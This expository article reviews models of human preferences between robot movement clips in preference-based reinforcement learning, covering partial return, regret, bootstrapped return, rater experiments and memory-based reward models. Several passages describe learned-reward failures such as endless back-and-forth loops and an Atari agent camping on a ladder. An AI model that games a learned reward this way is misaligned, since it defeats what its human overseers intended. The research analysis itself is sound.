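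The formula above can misjudge an action when its outcome depends on chance. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good outcome, yet the purchase has negative regret under the formula. Knox and colleagues therefore replace r + V(s′) with its average over the action's possible outcomes, usually written Q(s, a). The regret of a step is then V(s) − Q(s, a). Its negative, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the optimal advantage of the action, which is zero for the best action and below zero for any other. The version without this correction is called deterministic regret.

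Regret and partial return make identical predictions when two movements start in the same state, run to completion and involve no chance. V(start) is then the same for both movements and V(end) is zero, so only the partial returns differ. Comparisons of complete cup handovers from a fixed starting position therefore cannot show which model better describes people's preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human choices by comparing total reward over whole trajectories. It does not do this for short segments because the resulting labels would not match human judgements.

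### When partial return hides the goal

Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail the identifiability test even if people choose exactly as it predicts. One problem arises when people never make mistakes. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, and losing is worth −10. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if winning is worth 11, so it is the better choice, but −0.5 if winning is worth 9, so the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares clips of the outcomes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. The robot therefore cannot learn which action to take from these choices, however many it sees.

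A person's mistakes could in principle show how large the gap in reward is, because the logistic rule makes mistakes rarer as the gap grows. With rewards on this scale, however, the person would wrongly choose the safe clip over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Nobody will collect enough comparisons from human raters to tell these rates apart. Asking people to compare gambles instead of single outcomes would be more practical, and it is how the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction derives utilities.

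The same failure can happen without chance. Suppose an arm can release a cup with one abrupt step, which has a penalty of 2, or with two gentle steps. If each gentle step has a penalty of 0.5, the gentle release has a total penalty of 1 and is better. If each has a penalty of 1.5, the total is 3 and the abrupt release is better. In both cases, a person who compares one-step clips prefers a gentle step to the abrupt one. Longer clips would solve this case, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed clip length.

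The constant that comparisons of equally long clips leave undetermined is a more serious problem, because noisy choices cannot determine it either. If the arm gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, the predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the cup forever. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) has to work around the same limitation in its proofs.

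This matters only when the robot can affect how long the task lasts. Knox and colleagues suspect that it partly explains why researchers so often make every attempt at a task the same length. In their grid worlds, where the length varied, the partial return model did extremely badly until they extended clips that finished early with idle steps whose reward is fixed at zero. With this change, adding a constant c to the reward for every working step raises the total by 3c for a clip with three working steps and two idle ones, and by 5c for a clip with five working steps. The constant no longer cancels, so choices can reveal it.

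The discount factor is also impossible to recover from one-step segments. Discounting affects only the second step and later ones, so a one-step segment has the same score under any discount factor. The single frames that Katkuri and colleagues rank have this limitation. It matters because the discount factor can change what the robot should do. A reward of 3 that arrives two steps from now is worth 2.43 today at a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.75 at a factor of 0.5. A robot that could instead have a reward of 1 immediately should wait in the first case but not in the second.

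### What the positive result for regret assumes

Comparisons also identify the optimal policies if people judge segments by regret. The proof relies on regret having a known minimum. Optimal segments all have zero regret and every other segment has more, so the segments that a person never ranks below any other are exactly the optimal ones. Since the comparisons cover every segment, they show which actions are optimal in every state, and therefore which policies are optimal. The choice rule need not be logistic. It only has to favour the segment with less regret more than half the time and treat segments with equal regret as tied, so the result holds with or without mistakes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still cites this advantage over partial return.

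The proof relies on strong assumptions: that the person recognises optimal behaviour on sight, and that they judge decisions and ignore luck. In the example with the risky action, if winning is worth 11, a person who follows the regret model is indifferent between the clip of the win and the clip of the loss, and prefers both to the safe clip. Probably few people would choose a clip in which the robot loses 10 over one in which nothing happens, just because the gamble was a good bet. If they judge by outcomes, deterministic regret may describe them better, but then their choices again don't show whether winning is worth 11 or 9. Knox and colleagues think people can judge in either way, and that training or interface design could influence which they do.

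To predict even one choice, the robot must also work out the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers, and the proof assumes it does so exactly. With partial return, the robot doesn't need to plan until it has learned the reward.

### Regret is also a sum

People who choose by deterministic regret are still adding up steps, but the score for each step is

g = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

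instead of the task reward alone. In the example with the cup, each step towards it scores −1 + 1 = 0 and each step away scores −1 − 1 = −2. With chance events, g is the optimal advantage, which also depends only on the current state and action.

A robot that assumes partial return will learn these scores, because its learning algorithm fits per-step numbers whose sums predict the choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if the robot then maximises these scores as though they were the task reward.

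If the robot has learned the advantages exactly, it still behaves optimally. The best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so the robot gets the highest possible total, zero, by always choosing the best action. The discount factor no longer matters. Learning can also be easier than with the true reward, because the robot can tell immediately whether each step was a mistake. In simulations with 100,000 error-free comparisons, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with the learned advantages than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the partial return assumption has worked so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

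Learned advantages are never exact, though, and the undetermined constant can make the robot behave wrongly here too. Suppose the robot's estimates for the arm are all too high by 1.5. A step towards the cup then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so moving back and forth gains 1 every two steps and the arm never finishes. If the estimates are too high by only 0.5, the same two steps lose 1 and the arm goes to the cup.

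Knox and colleagues tested this idea in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people who chose by regret. They compared robots that maximised the total of the learned advantages with robots that took the action with the highest learned advantage at each step, which no constant can affect. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total correctly predicted which robot did better. Including idle steps after the end of the task moved the best action's score closer to zero in every state, but did not fully remove the error. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that partial return is safe to assume, since an arbitrary bias for or against finishing is still common.

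Advantages also depend on the surroundings. If someone puts a box on the table, a movement that used to be optimal may now hit the box, but its learned advantage is still zero. A robot that has the task reward can plan a new route.

### Goals and mistaken beliefs

Regret uses the true value of each state, which people may not know. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that allows for mistaken beliefs. Their bootstrapped return is

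partial return + V(end)

where V is now the person's own estimate of the reward still to come. Unlike the V in regret, it need not be correct or assume the best possible actions.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly in a grid. Clip A has a penalty of 1 and moves the robot left, while clip B has a penalty of 2 and moves it closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end chooses B, while someone who wrongly thinks the robot can exit on the left and reappear on the right chooses A. If the robot assumes that preferences follow regret, and its model of the grid correctly has no wraparound, it can explain the choice of A only by inferring a large reward on the left. A robot that fits bootstrapped return can instead attribute that choice to the person's high estimate of the value of being on the left, without inferring a large reward there.

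Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It rests on two axioms:

- Reward representation: some per-step reward function expresses the person's preferences over lotteries of infinite trajectories. A lottery with a higher long-run average reward is better, and if the averages are equal, the one with the larger cumulative lead is better.
- Alignment: the person has some policy and some dynamics in mind for what happens after a clip ends. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery over futures that follows from it.

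The theorem states that some reward function and value function together then reproduce all the person's preferences between clips. In any such pair, the reward function also expresses the person's preferences over infinite trajectories, however wrong their beliefs are. This is possible because the value estimates cancel when two clips end in the same state, so only the reward can explain the choice between them.

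The first axiom assumes that a per-step reward exists, so the theorem cannot support additivity. The second axiom includes a technical condition that the person believes a clip's effect on the future eventually fades. This excludes anyone who thinks a robot that breaks the only cup has changed things permanently. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states and actions can accommodate some preferences that violate the second axiom, including those based on partial return alone.

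In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, although one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The robot recovered the same reward from both sets of choices, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a lot of human effort for 25 states. Learning was slower with larger value estimates and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

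Marklund and Van Roy also work out whether a robot with unlimited data learns the right goal when it assumes the wrong model. They assume the robot itself knows how the environment works.

| How the person chooses | Robot assumes partial return | Robot assumes regret | Robot assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
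| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The first "Yes" does not contradict Knox and colleagues, because the settings differ. Here the task never ends, so adding a constant to every reward does not affect what the robot should do. Clips can also be of any length, so they can represent gambles. If the risky action can be repeated, a person can compare a clip with one win and one loss to a clip with two safe results. The clip with the win and the loss is better if a win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9.

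Bootstrapped return is also less compatible with additive models than regret is. Suppose one clip shows an arm starting far from a person's hand, moving near it and returning, and another shows the arm starting near the hand, withdrawing and returning. Both contain one approach and one withdrawal, so any sum of per-step rewards must give them the same score. Regret must too, because each clip ends where it began. Bootstrapped return favours the second clip if the person thinks more reward will follow when the arm is near, because it adds the end state's value without subtracting the starting state's. A consistent preference between these clips would refute every sum over the states as described, unless the state also recorded when the clip ends. If both clips start in the same state, the starting state's value no longer matters and an additive model can fit the choices again.

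### When value is mistaken for reward

Fitting a partial-return model to people who choose by bootstrapped return can do far more harm than mistaking advantage for reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for comparisons of single steps from the same state in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Both options have already earned the same reward, so the person chooses by the value of the next state. The robot attributes the whole difference to reward, and with unlimited data the reward it learns is the value function plus a constant.

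Their example has an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a reward of M. Each time the robot tries to leave the ordinary state, it succeeds with a small probability ε. It can then stay on the stepping stone or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the ordinary state. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a robot that keeps pursuing the goal averages about 1.12 per step. But a robot that treats value as reward stays on the stepping stone, because the stepping stone leads to the goal and so has a high value. This robot averages −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

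Advantage avoids this trap because it subtracts the value of the current state. Staying on the stepping stone is a bad decision, so its advantage is negative at every step. If value is used as the reward, the agent instead collects the stepping stone's value again at every step it stays. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, and show that in their example even a slight mixture causes the failure if M is large and ε is small.

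### Whose future behaviour the person has in mind

A value estimate depends on how the robot will act afterwards. Regret assumes that it will act perfectly, but the person may expect something clumsier. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the person believes the robot will follow. This score is still a sum over steps, and it can account for someone who finds the start of the wall clip alarming.

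Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should not always imagine a perfect robot. The quickest route for a flawless driver may run along a cliff edge, but a person who prefers that route may teach an imperfect car to drive off the cliff. In simulations on a grid with cliffs, they varied how often the robot acted at random and how often the simulated person expected it to. When the robot acted at random half the time, preferences based on the correct rate led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for preferences that assumed no random actions. But accurate beliefs were not always the most useful. When the robot acted at random 10% of the time, preferences that assumed no random actions led to an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for preferences based on the correct rate.

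Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use a score that falls between partial return and regret. It is the sum of the discounted rewards of every step except the last, plus an estimate of the total reward from the last step onwards if the robot keeps behaving as it has in the clip. The person only needs to extrapolate from the clip, not know the best policy. Their estimate can be too high or too low by up to some amount ν.

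This leads to a trade-off in how long clips should be. For clips of L steps, a discount factor γ and a total of N steps that the person has time to watch, Assmus and colleagues show that the error in estimating how well the policy performs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

Longer clips reduce the second term, because the person's guess about the future is discounted more heavily, but they increase the first, because the person has time for fewer comparisons. In a simulated running task, the best clip length rose with N, as the formula suggests. The simulated people used the actual rewards from the rest of each run instead of guessing, so the experiment does not show how well a real person can extrapolate from a clip.

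## Experiments in which people choose between two movements

To find out which formula people's choices follow, an experimenter needs to know what reward those people have in mind, which nobody knows for a real robot arm. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people a reward in a simple driving game, then asking which of two short drives they preferred. Knowing the reward, the researchers could calculate each drive's partial return and regret and compare both with people's choices.

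### A delivery van on a grid

A van moves one square at a time across a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Driving onto a coin earns $1 and driving into a roadblock costs $1. Coins stay in place, so the van can collect the same one repeatedly, but at best this cancels the cost of moving. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either event ends the drive.

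Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. The game is therefore a demanding test of the regret model, which assumes people recognise the best decisions when they see them.

The participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, where every reward was in dollars and the goal was to make as much money as possible. After two drives on the map used in the experiment, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move drives. They could answer that the left or right drive was better, that the two were the same, or that they couldn't tell. The analysis excluded the "can't tell" answers.

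The study excluded 93 of its 143 participants. Of these, 58 scored too low on a test of the rules, and the other 35 at some point preferred a drive that hit a sheep to one that did not. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences about 1,245 different pairs. Removing inattentive people is sensible, and both models predict that people will prefer a drive that avoids the sheep to one that hits it. But the test also gave credit for recognising that hitting a roadblock or crossing brick can be worthwhile, and people who recognise this probably look ahead, as the regret model assumes.

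One drive can collect more reward than another while leaving the van in a worse position, and the change in state value measures this difference in position. To separate the two influences, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of drives with the same difference in partial return, so that this difference could not explain why choices varied. People still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

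They then tested how well each formula predicted choices not used to fit it. The test loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a formula gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
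| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but both were far from predicting individual answers reliably. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because any of these models has a loss of at least 0.69 on every answer of "same".

The last row tells us more about additivity than the comparison between regret and partial return does. In a game without chance, both of those models sum per-step scores, so neither result could show that people do not add. The last model fits a separate weight to each part. With the largest weight scaled to 1, the weights were −0.53 for the start value, 1 for partial return and 0.94 for the end value, whereas regret requires −1, 1 and 1. If the start counts only about half as much as the end, the two values no longer combine into step-by-step changes, and the score is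 not a sum over the van's positions.

Taken literally, this is evidence against every additive model of these choices, but it is weak evidence. Knox and colleagues give no margin of error for the weights. They also use the state values of a perfect driver, which the game was designed to make hard to work out. Values closer to people's own estimates might give more equal weights.

### How well the van drove afterwards

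In the other test, Knox and colleagues used each model to learn a reward from the choices, found the best driving under that reward, and scored that driving by the true reward in dollars. On their scale, random driving gets 0, the best possible gets 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The learned rewards were also tested on 100 new maps with the same prices. On those maps, the regret model did better than the partial return model with some amounts of data and about equally well with others. In the worst cases, the partial return model failed about twice as often.

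Partial return did better in these results than in the first ones. With only the first 1,437 choices, partial return led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret led to 0.999. Knox and colleagues then collected more pairs to help partial return, including drives that finished early. Removing only the drives that finished early brought the score back to −12.7. Partial return fails here because comparisons of equally long clips leave the constant undetermined, so this failure is not evidence about how people choose.

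### From the van to a robot arm

The experiment shows that people who know a reward, and could add up what they see, also consider where a movement leads. The same is probably true when people judge clips of an arm reaching for a cup, since those clips also often stop before the arm reaches the cup.

Unlike a robot arm, the van has a state made up only of its position, so it has no speed, no jerk and no person sitting next to it. Each move has a stated price, and participants judged the drives by money they had learned to count, without feeling any discomfort. If people judge a handover by its most alarming moment, a game about driving costs is unlikely to reveal it. A drive of only three moves is also hard to divide into a peak, a middle and an end.

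The map also makes it unusually easy to look ahead, because it always shows the destination and everything in between, whereas a two-second video of an arm may not show what the arm will do next.

### Changing how people choose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the same van to test whether people can be influenced to express preferences that fit a particular model more closely. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a family of methods that includes learning from comparisons. The researchers tried four interventions, each with its own control group.

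- Displayed scores: one group saw the partial return of each drive and another saw its regret, under the name "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use the numbers.
- Training: one group learned to calculate partial return. Another learned to calculate the best final score still possible, which ranks drives from the same square exactly as regret does. Both practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12.
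- Training for a new game: people had the same training with the van, but then compared journeys by a spaceship in a game with different rewards.
- Wording: the control question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group instead answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of answers each model predicts correctly, assuming people always choose the option with the better score. The first figure in each pair is for the control group and the second is for the group the experimenters tried to influence.

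| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training for a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Wording | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All four interventions moved people significantly towards partial return, but only the first two moved them significantly towards regret. Regret had less room for improvement because it already predicted more of the control groups' answers in every experiment. People who had learned the regret rule also agreed with it more, rating it 6.3 out of 7 compared with 4.2 for partial return.

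In the original experiment, Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so regret's better predictions may have depended on that selection. The training and wording experiments help to settle this doubt, because most of their drives consisted of random moves and regret still predicted the control groups' answers better.

Fatigue may explain why regret training did not carry over to the spaceship. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated themselves as worse at the calculation. They still agreed more with the rule they had learned.

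Some of these effects are less impressive than they look. The trained groups answered new questions, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", which call for a calculation and hardly a preference. Even so, only about three quarters of the answers about the van matched the model. The significance tests also treat hundreds of choices as independent, although they came from nine or ten people per group. Exclusions in the training experiment were uneven too, with 9 of 19 people in the partial return group failing the checks, compared with 1 of 11 in the regret group.

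A follow-up added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so that a good decision can turn out badly. The question about decision-making was again meant to make people choose by regret, which ignores luck. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make them choose by the change in expected return, which includes luck. Neither question moved people significantly towards its intended measure, but the second moved them significantly towards regret, so even a small change of wording can have an unintended effect.

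Each of these models therefore describes how people answer a particular question given particular information, rather than a fixed fact about people. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves open whether the drive ends when the clip stops, and people who assume it continues have a good reason to care where the van ends up.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity to fit people's answers to the learning algorithm. The rewards learned from influenced choices were usually better, but getting people to follow a preference model did not guarantee this. People trained on partial return followed it well, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to limits on what comparisons of partial return can reveal.

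None of these experiments tried to move people towards a non-additive rule. Wording could probably do this if it can shift people from one sum to another. For example, asking people which handover had the more alarming moment is close to asking them to use the worst-moment rule.

### Beliefs about what the robot can do

People asked the same question about the same clips can choose differently depending on what they have already seen the robot do. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

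Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in all of them, and both clips in a pair showed the same route for the same length of time. The car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, it either overtook a slow vehicle or waited behind it. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the final analysis included 46 people in each group.

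People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the other person is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

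Beliefs about the car may not have caused the difference, since a crash could also remind people of danger in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked the two groups that saw a video what skills the car should learn. The language model GPT-4 rated the answers for safety, and its ratings were lower for the group that saw the crash. But people who have just watched a crash would probably mention it whatever they expected the car to do next. The main analysis also kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected confidence as well as preferences.

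This result does not count against additivity, because a score based on the viewer's expectations can still be a sum over steps.

### Why one failed sum does not rule out the others

The van experiments are evidence against modeling preference as the sum of the dollar rewards. For example, the best route to the destination might run over brick. In one clip, the van drives three squares along that route, for a partial return of −6. In the other, it drives three squares the wrong way on ordinary road, for −3. The model predicts a 5% chance that a person chooses the first clip, so it is wrong if nearly everyone chooses that clip.

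If each step's score also includes the change in state value, the totals become 0 and −6, and the probability of choosing the first clip is above 99%. To reject additivity itself, an experiment must produce choices that no assignment of scores to steps can explain.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use this flexibility to train robots. Their per-step reward is a designer's guess plus a correction that a neural network learns from comparisons. In one simulated test, they reversed the sign of the guess, so that good steps scored badly. A robot that used only the reversed guess could not learn the task, but one that also learned a correction reached a success rate of 100%. A computer program made the comparisons by adding up the true reward over each movement, so the choices were additive even though the designer's guess was badly wrong.

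Cao and colleagues also tested the method with five volunteers, who compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained without a designer's guess. The interface showed the total reward above each clip, but only as a "soft reference", because people do not judge by return alone. In the van experiment, a similar display raised agreement with partial return from 49% to 75%, even though participants were not told to use it. Comparisons made with such a display can train a robot, but they are poor evidence of how people judge movements without one.

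### Other reasons why a sum may fit badly

A test loss depends on both the assumed scores of the clips and the logistic rule that turns those scores into probabilities. If the logistic rule is wrong, even the correct scores can fit people's choices badly.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that the usual rule does not suit robot trajectories, because it treats all options as separate, however similar they are. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good, so the rule gives each a probability of one half. If we add a near copy of the left path, the rule gives each of the three paths a probability of one third. The chance of passing on the left rises to two thirds, although the left is no better than before. The LESS model makes similar paths share their probability, which keeps the left at about one half. In a user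 study, it explained people's behaviour better than the usual rule.

This correction cancels when there are only two clips, because each is equally similar to the other, so LESS does not invalidate the van results. The logistic rule could still be wrong in other ways. For example, it implies that a lead of 2 is equally easy to spot whether two clips are almost identical or differ in every respect, which seems unlikely.

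There is some evidence that regret's advantage does not depend on the logistic rule. The percentages in the table of interventions are calculated without that rule, and regret is ahead in every control group. Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of answering at random, which did not improve any model's loss.

The choice rule can still change a comparison, as it did with the spaceship. The control group's choices fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return when measured by test loss, but worse when measured by the percentage of correct predictions (73% for regret and 86% for partial return).

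People may also add up what they notice but fail to notice everything. In the cup handover, paths B and C contain the same lurch, halfway through B and at the end of C. Suppose 40% of viewers miss the lurch in B but everyone sees the one in C. Those who miss it nearly always choose B, and the rest are indifferent and split evenly. About 70% then choose B, which looks like a preference for good endings even though everyone is adding up what they noticed.

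*FARPLS*, by Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), is a labelling system that highlights unusual features of a trajectory and picks out the key frames of the video. In a study with 42 people, who each compared 105 pairs of pick-and-place movements, those who used it noticed more relevant details and labelled more consistently than those with a conventional interface. However, people may give a lurch more weight when the interface highlights it.

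### Swapping a shared part

An experimenter can test additivity directly even if nobody knows the reward. The test needs two openings that lead to the same state, one calm and one containing a lurch, and two endings, X and Y, that begin in that state. Each person chooses between X and Y after the calm opening and, at another point in the experiment, after the opening with the lurch.

Both clips in a pair have the same opening, which adds the same amount to both totals. If people judge clips by adding up per-step rewards, their preference between X and Y therefore cannot depend on the opening, whatever those rewards are.

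The two continuations that tripped up the peak–end rule can serve as endings: X has discomforts of 5 and 1, Y has 2 and 2, and the lurch has 8. With the logistic rule, the probabilities of choosing Y are:

| How people judge | After the calm opening | After the lurch |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sum, but the lurch halves the weight of everything after it | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Worst moment | 0.95 | 0.50 |
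| Average of worst and last moment | 0.73 | 0.38 |

Only the last rule reverses the majority. A reversal is the most convincing result because it depends only on people choosing the better-scoring option more often than not, and not on the logistic rule. A fall from 0.88 to 0.73 is harder to interpret, since the lurch might distract people and make their answers more random.

Random errors also make some people switch, but if the opening has no effect, about as many switch in one direction as in the other. Among 100 people whose preferences are additive, about 10 would switch from Y to X and about 10 from X to Y. If they instead judged each movement by the average of its worst and last moments, about 45 would switch from Y to X and about 10 from X to Y.

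Adding a shared ending to both movements is a stricter test than adding a shared opening. Suppose movement X contains the spill, which is worth −4 and halves the value of anything after it, while movement Y is a tedious detour worth −5. On their own, X is better. Now add the same pleasant ending, worth 6, to both. X is then worth −4 + 3 = −1 and Y is worth −5 + 6 = 1, so Y is better. These preferences satisfy the memorylessness axiom, and changing a shared opening could not reverse them, but a plain sum cannot produce the reversal caused by the shared ending.

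Both openings must leave the arm and the cup in the same position and moving at the same speed, or the endings would start from different states. The openings should also take the same time. Experimenters should say in the question that the movement ends when the clip stops, and check afterwards that people noticed the lurch.

People's beliefs about the robot are harder to control. A lurch suggests that the robot is unreliable, which could make people favour the gentler ending even if their preferences are additive. Showing everyone the lurch before the first comparison would help, because seeing it again would then reveal little new about the robot.

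None of the experiments described here swapped a shared part in this way. The swap would also not detect one departure from additivity, the low weight on the start value in the van data, because both clips in each pair start in the same state. Detecting it requires pairs whose clips start in different states.

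## Do models with memory fit human labels better?

Researchers usually test for memory in people's preferences by training two reward models on the same labels, one that scores each step on its own and one that also takes in earlier steps, and comparing the results. This is a less direct test than swapping a shared part. The models with memory often do better, but most of these comparisons measure how well a robot performs after training on the learned reward, not how well the reward model predicts people's choices.

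### A hidden state that builds up

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe a person who carries something forward from each step to the next. Let sₜ be the state at step t, aₜ the action and hₜ a hidden state. The person scores a trajectory as

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

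The function δ updates the hidden state h after each step. The formula differs from an ordinary sum only because the reward depends on h. If we knew h and added it to the state, the score would be an ordinary sum again.

In the cup handover, h could record whether the arm has startled the person, who might then feel every later discomfort twice as strongly. If a discomfort of 8 startles the person, a path with discomforts of 8, 2 and 2 totals 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, while one with 2, 2 and 8 totals 12. Without h, both total 12.

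Early and colleagues interpret the hidden state in two ways. It can be a feature of the environment that the person sees but the state omits, or something in the person's mind, such as mood. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we cannot determine from a good fit which interpretation is right.

No people labelled the data in these experiments. Programs calculated the total reward of each trajectory from rules with a hidden state, and the models learned from those totals instead of from comparisons. In four tasks an agent moved around a square, and the state contained only its position:

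- Timer: a treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and earns 1 per step afterwards.
- Moving: the treasure zone slides left and right.
- Key: the zone pays only after the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
- Charger: the zone pays more if the agent has spent longer in a charging zone.

In the fifth task, a lunar lander had to spend 50 steps on its pad, take off again and hover. The first four tasks had 5,000 labelled trajectories each, and the lander task had 9,762.

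Three of the models used an LSTM, a neural network that passes a memory from step to step. A fourth had no memory and scored each step separately. On the Key task, the mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's total was 7.76 for the model without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the LSTMs. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the best LSTM design did as badly as the model without memory did with correct labels.

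Early and colleagues chose rules that the step-by-step model could not express, so it was bound to fail. Their results show that an LSTM can recover a rule with memory, but they provide no evidence that people use such rules.

If the hidden state captures a bias such as the peak–end rule, a robot that maximises the learned reward might concentrate on one good moment and a good ending. Early and colleagues raise the question of whether it should do that or aim for the person's unbiased judgement, but they leave it open.

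### Weights that depend on the whole clip

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, go further and score a segment as

Σ wₜ(whole segment) × rₜ(steps 1 to t)

The logistic choice rule then turns two such scores into a probability. The score differs from a plain sum because the reward rₜ depends on everything up to step t, as it does with a hidden state, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including what happens after step t. If rₜ depended only on the current step and every weight were 1, the score would be the partial return.

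A transformer is a neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different steps. The first part of this model summarises the clip up to each step and produces a reward from that summary. The second part compares the summaries of all the steps to produce the weights. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards. If the weights were equal, the score would rank clips of the same length exactly as a sum does.

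A model that weights steps unequally can imitate rules that no additive model can. Suppose the weight of each step in the handover is proportional to exp(discomfort). On path B, with discomforts of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, the lurch at the third step gets 99.9% of the weight, so the path scores 7.99, almost the same as its highest discomfort. Path A, with a discomfort of 2 throughout, scores 2. The model therefore predicts that the person prefers A, as the worst-moment rule does.

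These weights can improve the prediction of choices, but the robot's objective doesn't include them. After fitting the model, Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards and train the robot to maximise their discounted sum. In this example, the plain totals are 10 for A and 8 for B, so a robot that minimises total discomfort would choose B, although the fitted model predicts that the person prefers A.

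The rewards create a similar mismatch, because they depend on up to 100 steps of history while the robot chooses its actions from the current state alone. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) observes that methods with LSTM and transformer rewards still use learning algorithms that assume no dependence on history. Kim and colleagues gave the robot some history too, by including the previous predicted reward in its input, but its average score in mazes fell from 49 to 38. They suspect the score fell because the algorithm had been tuned for robots without memory.

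### Human labels and additive labels

Kim and colleagues provided the human labels in this study themselves. They watched pairs of three-second clips and chose the clip that was more helpful for the task, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. The simulated robots were a four-legged "ant" in a maze, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and an arm that lifted a cube or moved a can.

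They compared the transformer with a step-by-step network and an LSTM, both of which used a sum with equal weights. They also repeated the experiment with labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher total task reward. The table gives average scores over eight runs, where 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. For the arm, the score is instead the percentage of successful attempts.

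| Tasks | Source of labels | Step by step | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in mazes | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Ant in mazes | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Hopper and walker | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Hopper and walker | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 |

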